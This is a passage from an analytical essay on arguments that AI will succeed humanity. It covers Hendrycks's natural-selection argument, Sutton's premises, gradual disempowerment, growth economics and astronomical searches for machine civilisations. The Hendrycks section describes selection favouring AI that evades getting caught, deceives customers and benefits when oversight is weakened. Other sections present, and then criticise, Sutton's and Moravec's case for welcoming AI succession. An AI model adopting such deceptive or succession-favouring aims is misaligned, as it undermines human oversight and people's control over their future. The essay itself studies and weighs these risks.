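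Moravec would let people turn themselves into powerful machines only if they gave up their vote, their pension and the right to live on Earth. In space, these former humans would meet companies that had outlived their owners and rewritten their own rules. Selection would be harsh, and anyone who failed to keep up would probably be absorbed. He also expected the space frontier to develop faster than Earth's "tame economy", so Earth would need defences against machines that improve more quickly than its own. He thought people could live comfortably in a machine-dominated economy for a long time, but would face replacement if their laws or defences failed.

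### Whether a merger would last

Kurzweil expects people to merge with machines, whose intelligence keeps growing while biological thought stays fixed. He imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent and a thousand times faster than today's. A year would be like a millennium to them.

His premise about growth is sound, since evolution will not noticeably improve the human brain in a century. But a merger lasts only if the biological part contributes something a machine could not do better alone. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated in 2024 that human behaviour, from typing to playing video games, conveys only about ten bits of information a second. Machines that had to wait for human input at that rate would be outcompeted by machines that worked without it.

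In chess, a merger of people and machines has already failed. For some years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, a strong player working with a program could beat a program alone, but programs became so good that the human partner added almost nothing. Professional players have still kept their jobs because audiences want to watch people, much as Moravec expected of entertainers.

### Natural selection among AI systems

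Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that evolution will apply to AI whatever its design. Natural selection needs only the three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out: individuals vary, each generation resembles the one before, and some variants spread faster than others. AI systems already meet all three, because companies use different models for different jobs, developers build each version on the last, and rivals copy successful designs.

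Hendrycks's second premise is that selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, meaning behaviour that, intentionally or not, spreads a design at the expense of others. He compares an agent told not to break the law with one told not to get caught breaking it. The second has more options, so it will sometimes earn more, and companies that use it will gain on their rivals. If companies copy the second design 10% more often in each generation, its share rises from 1% to half in about 48 generations. At one new model every four months, that takes 16 years, but Hendrycks thinks AI generations could eventually last minutes.

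He cites the Price equation, which describes how selection changes a trait in any population. Applied to selfishness, it gives:

change in average selfishness = [Cov(w, z) + E(w × d)] / W

Here z is how selfishly a design behaves, w is the number of successors it leaves, and W is the average of w. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive if the more selfish designs leave more successors. In the second term, d is the difference in selfishness between a design and its successors, and E is the average over all designs.

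In wild animals, d averages close to zero because mutations are mostly small and random, so the covariance determines the outcome. Engineers deliberately change each model before releasing the next, and can make d strongly negative. Customers and regulators can also make the covariance negative by rejecting products that deceive them. Dog breeders did something similar, and the animals they produced depend on people. *The selfish machine*, a reply to arguments of this kind, places examples of selection on a scale from typical to marginal. Computer viruses are marginal because, although the most infectious ones survive, intelligent designers have often written them.

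Hendrycks replies that competition will weaken people's control over which AI systems are selected. A company whose system has run for months without an error will cut its checks to save money. Customers may also select for deception without knowing it, because a system that only appears useful can sell as well as one that is useful. His argument is therefore strongest where buyers cannot easily judge what they are getting. He concedes that coordination on an unprecedented scale could prevent the competition and thwart natural selection.

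### Sutton's four premises

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (a way of training AI by trial and error), gave the shortest case for succession in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. It has four premises:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single, dominant view of how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
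3. They will not stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that succession to AI "or AI-enabled, augmented humans" is inevitable. That conclusion covers both replacement and merger, so people cannot tell from the argument which one to expect.

Recent progress in AI makes the second and third premises plausible. The first describes the present, but the conclusion holds only if it stays true for as long as succession takes. Countries can also restrict a technology without a world government, as they did with the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. The fourth premise is the most doubtful. Physicists designed the atomic bomb, but politicians and generals decided how to use it. Sutton could answer that the gap between physicists and presidents is tiny compared with the gap between people and a superintelligence.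 People did gain control over chimpanzees. But people design AI systems, choose their goals and own the buildings that house them, and chimpanzees never had such power over people.

### Gradual disempowerment

Joy also quotes an older argument that people could become dependent on machines without the machines ever seizing power. As society grows more complex, people let machines make more decisions because the results are better. Eventually nobody understands the decisions well enough to take them over again, and switching the machines off would amount to suicide. Kurzweil had reproduced the passage in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and Joy was disturbed to find that its author was Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber. Joy called Kaczynski criminally insane but saw some merit in the reasoning.

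Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) develop this argument more fully in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They claim that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems need human work and thought. In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending, and workers have received around 60% of GDP for over a century. If AI does the work, companies no longer need employees and governments no longer need taxpayers, so both can drift away from what people want. Drift in one system worsens drift in the others, because companies that profit from AI can use the money to influence politics and culture.

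In the milder form of this outcome, relative disempowerment, people stay rich but control a shrinking part of the economy. For example, if total output grows by 10% a year and human incomes by 2%, after fifty years people will be 2.7 times richer, but their share of output will have fallen by a factor of 44. In the more severe form, absolute disempowerment, people cannot afford land, energy or food, as in Moravec's free market.

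Moravec expected the vote to protect people, because voters would control the robot companies through taxes. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that a state funded by those taxes would keep listening to voters. Oil states offer some evidence for this doubt, since many of them collect little tax from their citizens and give them little say. Norway, however, was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969 and remains one. This suggests that strong institutions can survive when a state loses one reason to listen to its citizens, but Norway still needs Norwegians as workers, soldiers and officials.

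Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes the problem worse. Societies usually also produce feedback that counters it, because people who lose work or influence organise, strike, vote for new parties or fight. Jedlička expects conflict to start before the most powerful AI arrives, because people respond to what they think is coming. Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance, but argue that economic pressure in one area would undermine efforts to resist in another. Neither side can measure which kind of feedback would be stronger. The objection is a reason to think that a smooth loss of human power is less likely, but people could still lose power through conflict.

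### Elasticity of substitution

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which companies change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If computing becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour and companies use 2% more of it per worker, the elasticity is 2, and spending on computing rises relative to wages. If the elasticity is below 1, companies still use more computing per worker, but spending on it falls relative to wages.

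A standard formula shows how much depends on this number:

output = [s × C^r + (1 − s) × L^r]^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/elasticity

C is computing and L is labour, and both start at 1. The starting share of income that goes to computing is s. At an elasticity of exactly 1, the formula becomes C^s × L^(1 − s). The table shows the effect of a million times more computing, with the same number of workers and s at 5%.

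| Elasticity | Output | Computing's share of income | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.05 times | almost zero | 1.1 times |
| 1 | 2 times | 5% | 2 times |
| 1.25 | 16 times | 45% | 9 times |
| 2 | 2,600 times | 98% | 51 times |

At an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, even unlimited computing would add only about 5% to output, because every product would still need human work. At an elasticity of 2, nearly all income would go to machines, leaving workers far less powerful in relative terms, although each would earn 51 times as much as before.

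*Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2017) found the same pattern in a growth model. Nordhaus kept the number of workers fixed, let capital improve by 10% a year and set the elasticity at 1.25. Growth went "off the charts" after about 70 years, and by year 80 wages were growing by 200% a year. Almost all income went to capital, but the amount workers received still grew enormously.

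This result depends on workers remaining at least slightly different from machines. If a machine can do everything a worker can, nobody will pay the worker more than the machine costs. The model also leaves out scarcity of land and energy. Once machines and people compete for these, a worker's wage can fall below the price of food, as happened with horses. Nordhaus's model therefore does not refute Moravec's argument, but it shows that a machine-dominated economy could still make workers much richer.

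### Nordhaus's six tests

Nordhaus looked for signs of an approaching economic singularity, which he defined as growth above 20% a year. Most of his American data end between 2012 and 2015.

| What an approaching singularity predicts | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Close to 1 | Ambiguous |
| Faster productivity growth | A peak in the 1950s, and about 1% a year from 2000 to 2014 | Negative |
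| A rising share of income for capital | Up by nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | A slow fall since 1960 | Negative |
| Information technology and software becoming a larger share of capital | A rise, led by intellectual property such as software | Positive |
| Rapid hidden gains in industries that use computers | No broad gains | Negative |

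The two positive results suggest that the singularity is far away. In the model, growth passes 20% a year once capital receives about 80% of income. At the recent rate of increase, capital would reach that share around 2100, give or take 20 years. The trend in information capital would take more than a century to lead to a singularity.

Nordhaus also tested whether consumers shift their spending towards products that get cheaper quickly. Across 89 categories from 1929 to 2012, the products whose prices fell fastest generally took a slightly smaller share of spending. This slowed the growth of total consumption by about 0.1% a year. Economists call this effect Baumol's cost disease. As goods from efficient industries become cheap, people spend more of their money on services such as health care and education, where productivity rises slowly.

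The tests are good evidence that cheap computing had not transformed the economy by 2014, after seventy years of exponential growth in computing power, which counts against inferring displacement directly from that growth. They are weaker evidence about what will happen next, because, as Nordhaus points out, the elasticity need not stay constant and seems to have risen recently. He also gives an example of how it could jump. An aircraft that needs one pilot instead of two doubles output per pilot, but a drone that needs none makes output per pilot infinite. Data from piloted aircraft cannot show what happens when no pilot is needed.

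AI was still a small part of the economy in July 2026, when the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic was less than 0.1% of world output.

### Quiggin's knife-edge

The economist John Quiggin (2005), in *Singularity draft review*, asked what happens to total spending on computing as computing gets cheaper. This depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise for each 1% fall in price. If purchases grow faster than the price falls, computing takes up a growing share of the economy, which then grows at roughly the speed of Moore's law. If purchases grow more slowly, computing becomes almost free and stops mattering to growth, and the rest of the economy carries on as before. Quiggin argued that steady growth of about 3% a year continues only if the elasticity stays very close to one.

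Suppose the economy stays the same size and spending on computing starts at 1% of it. Suppose also that a dollar buys 49% more computing each year, as Epoch AI estimated for AI chips.

| Elasticity of demand | What happens to spending on computing |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | Reaches half the economy in about 20 years |
| 1.1 | Reaches half the economy in about 98 years |
| 1 | Stays at 1% |
| 0.9 | Halves about every 17 years |

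A small difference in elasticity therefore matters more than any likely error in the rate at which computing gets cheaper. Quiggin illustrated the effect of a high elasticity with communications, where productivity rose by 4 or 5% a year for decades, then by about 70% a year after 1990 as communication became digital. He also said the elasticity might stay near one, because in problems such as weather forecasting, each equal step in accuracy can take a much larger increase in computing than the last.

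Quiggin reissued the essay in November 2026 as *The singularity and the knife-edge*, with a new preface about the AI boom. He writes that if superintelligent agents arrive, AI will grow fast enough to take over the economy. Otherwise, it will transform some fields, such as coding and mathematics, but leave others largely unaffected, and most of the money invested in data centres will be lost. He finds the second outcome "a bit more plausible" at the moment, citing a chart showing that spending on AI tokens has levelled off, but says nobody can be sure.

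Chip sales seem to suggest the opposite. According to Epoch AI, quarterly purchases of computing rose 40-fold from 2023 to 2025, while the amount of computing a dollar buys rose 2.5-fold. Taken at face value, these figures imply an elasticity of about 4. But AI also became far more capable in those years, and companies were buying chips for customers they hoped to have later. Chip purchases cannot settle Quiggin's question of whether those customers will pay.

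### Growth models that disagree

Recent models of AI and growth lead to opposite conclusions because they rest on different assumptions about which tasks machines can do. In 2025 the economist Pascual Restrepo modelled a world where computers can do all economically valuable work. In the long run, growth in this model depends on computing power, labour's share of income tends to zero, and nobody earns more than it would cost to have a computer do the same job.

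That limit on wages could be very low. An H100 chip bought for $26,000 and run for five years costs about 66 cents an hour, including electricity but not the server or the building. Computing power equal to one brain would therefore cost about 3 cents an hour by Moravec's estimate, 33 cents by Carlsmith's and $6.60 by Kurzweil's. All three are below the American federal minimum wage of $7.25. But no company can yet buy a program that runs on that hardware and does everything a person does, and much work also needs a body.

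*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) changes Restrepo's model to allow for physical work. Moravec's paradox is the observation that reasoning is easier for machines than seeing and moving, which evolution has refined for hundreds of millions of years. The revised model assumes that some physical tasks are bottlenecks, so output cannot grow without limit unless the amount of that work also grows or its value rises without limit. If the total supply of computing is finite, human work survives as long as these tasks take a very large amount of computing to automate. If computing grows without limit, human work survives only if at least one essential physical task cannot be automated with any amount of computing.

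The second condition is hard to believe, because a human body does such tasks on about 100 watts and no law of physics restricts them to living tissue. The first is more plausible, since physics limits computing. But "very expensive" has to mean expensive compared with the other things computers could do, and that comparison will change as robots improve.

Other models differ over what limits growth before full automation. *GATE* (2025) describes a loop in which investment buys computing, computing automates tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. Output can then grow several times faster than it does now, but the model does not fully capture limits such as electricity supply and chip factory capacity.

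*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies the elasticity of substitution to AI research, using data from AI companies. In the baseline version, computing and researchers are strong substitutes, so AI systems that do research could speed up progress without many more chips. A second version accounts for the growing amount of computing that experiments on the newest models need each year. The estimated elasticity then falls to about zero, which means extra AI researchers achieve little unless the supply of chips grows with them. Hanson had asked Moravec for this number in 1998, and the data are still consistent with both estimates.

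### Whether people could choose otherwise

All these arguments assume that people will keep building more capable machines. In an exchange with Kurzweil published in 2002, More worried that people who thought the singularity inevitable would stop taking responsibility for the future. Kurzweil called halting progress "essentially impossible". He compared laws and ethical objections to stones in a river, which the water flows around.

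The historian Alex Roland, whom Jedlička cites, describes technology as a door that people open when they invent something and then decide whether to go through. In 2026 many of the people who had developed advanced AI asked for more time. In July, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI development. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that development needed to slow down, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

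These calls are the kind of negative feedback that Jedlička expected, because forecasts of dangerous AI changed what people did before the danger arrived. But their supporters want to delay more powerful AI rather than give it up, and Amodei writes that progress "will still seem fast". Even if the world's AI computing grew at half its recent pace, machines would match all human brains only about five years later, by Carlsmith's estimate.

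Moravec replied in 1978 that no society could safely refuse machines that its rivals would use. The employees' statement describes the same problem, with each company and country under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Amodei likewise writes that holding back altogether could leave AI in the hands of authoritarian powers. White, in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, reports mixed reactions from policymakers, and Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, notes that other forces were still pushing for faster development.

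Competition makes restraint difficult but not impossible. After signing the 1972 treaty against biological weapons, the Soviet Union secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Advanced AI should be easier to monitor than germs, because it needs huge data centres and chips that only a few companies can make. Monitoring may get harder, though, because better algorithms keep reducing the computing needed for a given ability.

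The longer a ban on AI has to last, the more likely it is that some developer will break it, which favours Kurzweil's side of this dispute. If the chance of failure is 1% a year, a ban has about a 37% chance of lasting a century, and at 5% a year it has less than a 1% chance. But people could also avoid replacement without a permanent ban, by deciding who owns the machines, what goals the machines have and which decisions stay with people. Moravec's own plan for Earth consists almost entirely of such choices.

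### Whether successors would be worth having

Some advocates of succession think it would be good as well as likely. Moravec called intelligent machines a possible "worthy successor" to humanity. Sutton told Patel that people should be proud of starting a new stage in the history of the universe, in which intelligent things design one another instead of copying themselves without understanding how they work. He thinks people can choose whether to see AI systems as their offspring or as strangers.

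Much depends on whether the successors would be conscious. Joy recalls the philosopher John Searle telling Kurzweil in 1998 that people could not become robots or fuse with them, because robots could not be conscious. Searle held that running the right program does not by itself produce a mind, just as simulating digestion on a computer does not digest anything. Functionalists disagree, and no accepted test can settle the question, because a machine without experience could learn from human writing how to talk about feelings.

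Machines could displace people even if Searle is right that running a program does not make a machine conscious, just as tractors displaced horses. But if he is right and such machines replaced all biological life, nobody would be left to enjoy what the machines achieved, or for whom anything mattered, however intelligent the machines were.

Suppose instead that the machines are conscious and live well. A utilitarian who adds up everyone's wellbeing might then accept human extinction if it led to a much larger population. The sum can favor replacement even if the machines are probably not conscious. If 8 trillion machine minds replaced 8 billion people, a 1% chance that the machines were conscious would give an expected 80 billion conscious minds, ten times as many as before. Many philosophers see such results as a reason to reject adding up wellbeing in this way. On their view, happiness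 for new beings does not compensate the people who die or lose control of their lives, just as parents could not justify killing a child by having two more.

Moravec's comparison with children has a similar weakness, because children do not cause their parents' deaths. Sutton accepts part of this objection, since he told Patel that change should be voluntary. That condition would rule out most ways replacement could happen, including Moravec's free market, where people disappear because they cannot afford food.

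Sutton's talk abstract in *The future of AI* describes AI as the inevitable next step in the development of the universe, "in which case it should be embraced". But inevitability is not a reason to embrace something. Everyone's death is inevitable, and people still try to postpone it. Evolution does not support the conclusion either, because it favors whatever spreads. Hendrycks notes that lions leave more offspring when they kill their rivals' cubs, but this does not make the killing good.

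Patel accepted all four of Sutton's premises but would not welcome the result without knowing more about it. He said a Russian who wanted change in the 1900s should have asked what kind before supporting the Bolsheviks. He compared building AI to raising children, saying that parents cannot plan their children's lives but can teach them to be honest and to refuse to do harm. Sutton doubted that people could agree on universal values, and Patel answered that this does not stop parents from teaching their children values. Sutton's premises are consistent with both a future full of happy minds and one with no minds.

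## What astronomical searches say about machine civilisations

If machines from Earth will eventually spread through space, machines from older planets should have done so already. Astronomers can look for them, so this last step of the transhumanist argument can be partly tested today.

Other civilisations could have had a long head start. In *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*, Ćirković and Bradbury cite calculations that the Milky Way's Earth-like planets have a median age of about 6.4 billion years, some 1.8 billion more than the Earth. A spacecraft at 1% of the speed of light would cross the galaxy in about 10 million years, so a civilisation 1.8 billion years ahead of ours would have had time for about 180 crossings. Yet nobody has found any sign of another civilisation. Astronomers call this puzzle the Fermi paradox.

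### Kurzweil's inference that we are first

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil argued that a civilisation with radio needs one century, or at most two, to harness the energy of a star. Its machines would then expand at close to the speed of light. If millions of civilisations had arisen over billions of years, almost all of those ahead of us would be ahead by more than a few decades, and they should have reached us or become obvious long ago. He concluded that such civilisations probably do not exist and that "we are in the lead".

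Kurzweil admitted that it looks very unlikely that we are the first technological civilisation, given the number of planets. He defended the idea with the anthropic principle, which says that observers can only find themselves where observers can exist. This principle may explain why we see laws of physics that permit life, and Kurzweil thought it also explains why we are first.

Nobody can exist in a universe without life, but people could easily exist in one where another species built computers first. The anthropic principle therefore helps Kurzweil only if an earlier civilisation would have taken over the Earth before people evolved. His theory implies this, because he expects machine intelligence to fill nearly all the matter around it. But in that case people would find their own region empty no matter how common such civilisations were elsewhere, so an empty region cannot show that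 we are alone.

Fast expansion also gives little warning. Suppose a civilisation began to expand T years ago at a fraction v of the speed of light. We can see it only if it started less than T light-years away, and it has already reached us if it started within v × T light-years. Ignoring the expansion of space, the share of the visible volume from which it would not yet have reached us is 1 − v³. This share is 87.5% at half the speed of light but only 3% at 99% of it, so most of the civilisations we could see expanding that fast would already be here.

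Kurzweil considered whether other civilisations might exist but not have arrived yet, and replied that searches would still fail. That is true, but it weakens his conclusion from "we are first in the universe" to "nobody has reached us". He also considered whether advanced visitors might be hiding, and found it odd that millions of civilisations would all choose to hide.

A civilisation that can collect its star's energy may need surprisingly little of it to reach other galaxies. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg estimated the requirements in *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013). In their scenario, machines take the planet Mercury apart, use the material to build solar collectors around the Sun, and launch self-copying probes towards every reachable galaxy. Probes travelling at 99% of the speed of light could reach about four billion galaxies, and launching them would take roughly six hours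 of the Sun's output. Divided equally, that energy could accelerate about 3.6 tonnes towards each galaxy if none were wasted. Each probe must also survive collisions with dust and carry fuel to slow down.

The estimate shows that energy is not the obstacle, but it doesn't show that the project would work, because nobody has built a self-copying probe. It also makes the lack of any sign of alien civilisations harder to explain. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated that civilisations in millions of other galaxies could have reached us by now, so any explanation has to cover those galaxies as well as the Milky Way.

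### Whether most intelligence would be artificial

Without relying on computing trends, the historian of science Steven Dick argued in 2003 that cultural evolution may have produced "a postbiological universe in which machines are the predominant intelligence" (quoted by Ćirković and Bradbury). His premise, the Intelligence Principle, is that improving and preserving knowledge is the central force in cultural evolution, so any species that can improve its intelligence will. Culture changes much faster than biology, so a civilisation that lasts for millions of years has ample time to replace or redesign its thinkers.

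This is a reasonable argument about very old civilisations, if any exist. It depends on how long civilisations last and on a principle that Dick drew from humans, the only technological species anyone has observed.

De Visscher (2020), in *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos*, tried to put numbers on the comparison with the Drake equation. This estimates N, the number of civilisations in the Milky Way that others could detect:

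N = R × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

R is the number of stars that form each year, fp is the fraction of stars with planets, and ne is the number of habitable planets per star. The next three factors are the fractions of those planets on which life, intelligence and detectable technology appear. L is how long a civilisation stays detectable.

Most of these values are unknown, so De Visscher gave each a wide range and drew from the ranges at random, 100,000 times per simulation. Artificial intelligence had to meet an extra condition, because a biological species must first build it. De Visscher assumed the lifetimes and tried three combinations of them.

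| Median lifetime in years: biological, artificial | Median number in the galaxy: biological, artificial | Biology "dominates" | AI "dominates" | Neither exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 and 1 million | 0.46 and 0.68 | 16% | 48% | 36% |
| 1 million and 1 million | 68 and 0.68 | 29% | 48% | 23% |
| 1,000 and 100 million | 0.46 and 103 | 3% | 75% | 22% |

De Visscher concludes that AI is the most likely form of intelligence in every case, but the numbers of each kind follow the assumed lifetimes closely. When both kinds last equally long, biological civilisations are about 100 times as numerous. (The ranges in the paper imply a ratio nearer ten, so the simulation seems to have penalised AI more than intended.)

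AI still "dominates" in that case because De Visscher counts a simulated galaxy as artificial if it contains at least one artificial intelligence, however many biological civilisations it also contains. De Visscher's reason is that machines would spread faster, but this assumes much of what a reader might want the simulation to show. If galaxies with at least one biological civilisation were counted as biological instead, biology would dominate in more than half of the runs with equal lifetimes.

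The same rule produces the paper's 99.5% chance that AI dominates the visible universe. The rule requires only one artificial intelligence, and with so many galaxies, at least one almost certainly exists somewhere in the simulation. De Visscher also left out the possibility that life is extraordinarily rare, and tested it separately. In that test, the galaxy was empty about 95% of the time and the universe about 70%.

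De Visscher suggests that we see none of these machines because they ignore us and avoid detectable signals as a waste of resources. This fits badly with a calculation that counts *detectable* intelligences. *Will recent advances in AI result in a paradigm shift in Astrobiology* (Gale, Wandel and Hill, 2019) suggests that advanced machines may communicate by quantum entanglement, which we could not overhear. Kurzweil had already noted that entanglement alone transmits only randomness, not messages.

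### Looking for waste heat from galaxies

Any civilisation that uses energy releases heat, even if it sends no radio signals. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed searching for this heat. A Dyson sphere is any collection of structures, such as a swarm of satellites, that captures much of a star's light. Such a swarm would dim the star's visible light and, at around room temperature, glow in the infrared at wavelengths near 10 micrometres.

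If machines surrounded many of a galaxy's stars in this way, the galaxy would look unusual. The Ĝ (G-HAT) project searches for such galaxies. In 2015 its astronomers examined about 100,000 sources from WISE, a space telescope that mapped the sky in infrared, and found no obvious case. They selected galaxies by colour, which dust can also change, so they could rule out only civilisations that used at least 50 to 80% of a galaxy's starlight.

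Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, reached much lower levels by studying fewer galaxies in more detail. They took brightness measurements of 129 nearby galaxies at 24 wavelengths and modelled each galaxy's stars, dust and central black hole. They then checked whether adding Dyson spheres improved the fit.

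The researchers added artificial waste heat to the data at 11 levels, from none to half of the starlight, to test how much they could detect. In elliptical galaxies, which are mostly old and contain little dust, they detected half of the artificial signals once the simulated Dyson spheres captured 4 to 5% of the light. Spiral galaxies needed about 20%, because warm dust around young stars hides the signal. None of the 129 real galaxies showed evidence of Dyson spheres.

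If a fraction f of galaxies have detectable Dyson spheres, the chance of finding none in N suitable galaxies is (1 − f)^N. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for f gives the largest fraction that is still plausible after a search finds none.

| Share of starlight captured | Galaxies where the method would work | Upper limit on such galaxies |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 14.6% |
| 10% | 28 | 10.1% |
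| 25% | 112 | 2.6% |

These limits are consistent with many galaxies being occupied. If one galaxy in a hundred had Dyson spheres capturing a quarter of its light, a sample of this size would still have about a one in three chance of missing them all. Curtis and colleagues plan to extend the method to about ten million galaxies, though with fewer wavelengths and therefore less sensitivity.

Other searches cover more galaxies but have different weaknesses. In 2016 Brian Lacki looked for galaxies hidden entirely behind very cold structures and found none among roughly three million, but this does not rule out partly covered galaxies. Huang and colleagues, in *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies* (2026), limited waste heat to 1.7 to 2.9% of starlight in about 20,000 galaxies. Curtis and colleagues object that these limits are averages based on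 the Milky Way's brightness, not measurements of each galaxy. Huang and colleagues also excluded galaxies with the infrared colours of black holes or intense star formation, which a civilisation might have too.

Black holes cause the worst confusion. Dust around the one in the galaxy M77 glows so much like a Dyson swarm that, in the model, a swarm could account for 18% of the starlight. When Curtis and colleagues excluded the galaxy's centre, the figure fell to 10%, with a wide margin of error. Machines spread across a galaxy should glow wherever there are stars, so the drop suggests that the black hole is responsible.

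All these searches can detect only enormous projects. Curtis and colleagues cite an estimate that solar panels in space now produce about 40 megawatts of waste heat. An astronomer in the Large Magellanic Cloud, a small neighbouring galaxy, could detect us with their method only if we captured at least 15 times the Sun's entire output. SpaceX's planned million satellites, at 100 gigawatts in total, would fall short of that by a factor of more than 10^16.

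### Project Hephaistos and its seven candidates

Within the Milky Way, astronomers can search for Dyson spheres around single stars. In the second *Project Hephaistos* paper, Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024) combined data on about five million stars from three surveys and looked for unexplained infrared light. Seven candidates passed their filters, all of them M dwarfs, which are small, cool stars. The extra infrared light would fit Dyson spheres that captured about 7 to 17% of each star's light.

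Dust from colliding planets can also glow in the infrared, but astronomers have rarely seen so much of it around M dwarfs, except young ones. Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026), in the project's third paper, found that the seven stars look like ordinary adult M dwarfs. That left a simpler possibility, that the infrared light comes from distant galaxies behind the stars. WISE blurs together objects less than about 6 arcseconds apart at one of the wavelengths used, and about 12 at the other. (An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree.)

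| Candidate | Distance in light-years | Starlight captured, if a Dyson sphere | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 470 | 8% | Radio source nearby suggests a background galaxy |
| B | 690 | 7% | Strong evidence of a background source |
| C | 720 | 14% | Strong evidence of a background source |
| D | 690 | 16% | Background galaxy confirmed |
| E | 900 | 8% | Background galaxy confirmed |
| F | 860 | 17% | No clear sign of a background source |
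| G | 820 | 13% | Radio source nearby suggests a background galaxy |

Ren, Garrett and Siemion found the first signs of contamination in *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates* (2024). They checked radio surveys and found sources within about 5 arcseconds of candidates A, B and G. M dwarfs seldom produce steady radio signals that strong, but galaxies with active black holes often do. In *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026), Ren, Garrett and colleagues compared each star's position with the centre of the infrared light. They found clear contamination at B and C but no obvious sign of it at D, E or F.

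Images from the James Webb Space Telescope settled the question for D and E. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in the project's fourth paper, report a galaxy about one arcsecond from each star. A Dyson sphere of the expected size would be less than 0.01 arcseconds wide, so the telescope could not have separated it from its star. The archival check had missed both galaxies, so F's clean result in the same check is weak evidence that F differs from D and E.

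Suazo and colleagues had expected background galaxies to affect only a minority of the candidates. They estimated that about 12 stars in a million would have a suitable galaxy close behind them, and applied this rate to the 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at the two longest wavelengths, which gives two or three cases. But a faint star could have entered that group only because a galaxy behind it supplied the infrared light. Applying the rate to all five million stars gives about 60 cases, although Zackrisson and colleagues think other filters would have removed many of them.

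Project Hephaistos therefore has no confirmed Dyson sphere. Its sample is also less than one in 20,000 of the Milky Way's stars.

### Rival explanations of the silence

The simplest explanation is that intelligent life is rare. De Visscher reports that when Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord combined published estimates for the Drake equation in 2018, we were alone in the galaxy in about 30% of the combinations. The average estimate can still be thousands of civilisations, because a few optimistic combinations give huge numbers. Life appeared on Earth soon after the planet cooled, which might suggest that it starts easily, but intelligence took billions of years more. One planet is too small a sample to show how likely either is.

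A second possibility is that advanced machines exist but stay compact. Ćirković (2008), in *Against the Empire*, contrasts an "empire-state", which keeps colonising, with a "city-state", which makes the best use of what it has. He argues that transhumanists are inconsistent because they expect to escape biology but assume that machines will keep the biological urge to fill every available space. Distance also makes a large computer inefficient, since a signal to the nearest star and back takes about 8.5 years. That wait would feel like 8.5 million years to the minds Kurzweil imagines, which run a million times faster than ours.

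Machine civilisations could expand without any biological urge, which is the weak point in the argument that they would not. Hendrycks's argument about natural selection applies here. If machines vary and some of them copy themselves across space, those will become the most numerous. Ćirković mentions a proposal that efficient city-states might hold back would-be empires, but the city-states would have to succeed everywhere.

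Ćirković also argues that an efficient civilisation would be almost invisible, just as well-designed street lamps send little light into the sky. This argument works for radio signals but less well for heat. A civilisation that uses all of a star's energy must eventually release all of it as heat, however efficiently it computes. It could hide by using less energy or by radiating at a lower temperature, but a surface at a tenth of the temperature needs 10,000 times the area to release the same heat. He concedes that the astronomical evidence for city-states is not conclusive by itself.

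In 2017 Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković proposed the third explanation, that machines are waiting for the universe to cool. Cooling lowers the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. A civilisation that saved its resources until space had cooled from today's 2.7 kelvin to its final temperature could erase about 10^30 times as many bits with them.

Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel objected in 2019 that the argument for waiting until the universe cools misapplies the Landauer limit. A computer that erases a bit has to move disorder somewhere else, but it can transfer that disorder to any system that is still orderly, one bit for each bit erased, instead of releasing it into empty space as heat. The universe contains vast numbers of such systems now, and waiting does not improve that ratio. If this objection is right, machines have no thermodynamic reason to wait.

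*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Ivliev, 2026) proposes that machines would expand quietly. A civilisation whose robots can build and repair things in space without help could send small probes to other stars as backups of its knowledge. Accelerating a 10-kilogram probe to 1% of the speed of light takes 12.5 gigawatt-hours, which would cost about $1.25 million at ten cents a kilowatt-hour. Launching one probe a year for 10,000 years would provide one for each of the roughly 10,000 star systems within 100 light-years. None of this would produce noticeable waste heat.

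Since such probes would take few resources, Ivliev argues that at least some old civilisations would have sent them, even if most declined. He takes the absence of any known probe in the Solar System as a sign that no old civilisation nearby reached this stage. But astronomers have hardly searched for small, inactive objects on the Moon or among the asteroids. His argument also weakens his own proposal, because the same reasoning makes it unlikely that every old civilisation would stay quiet.

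### What silence implies for our own machines

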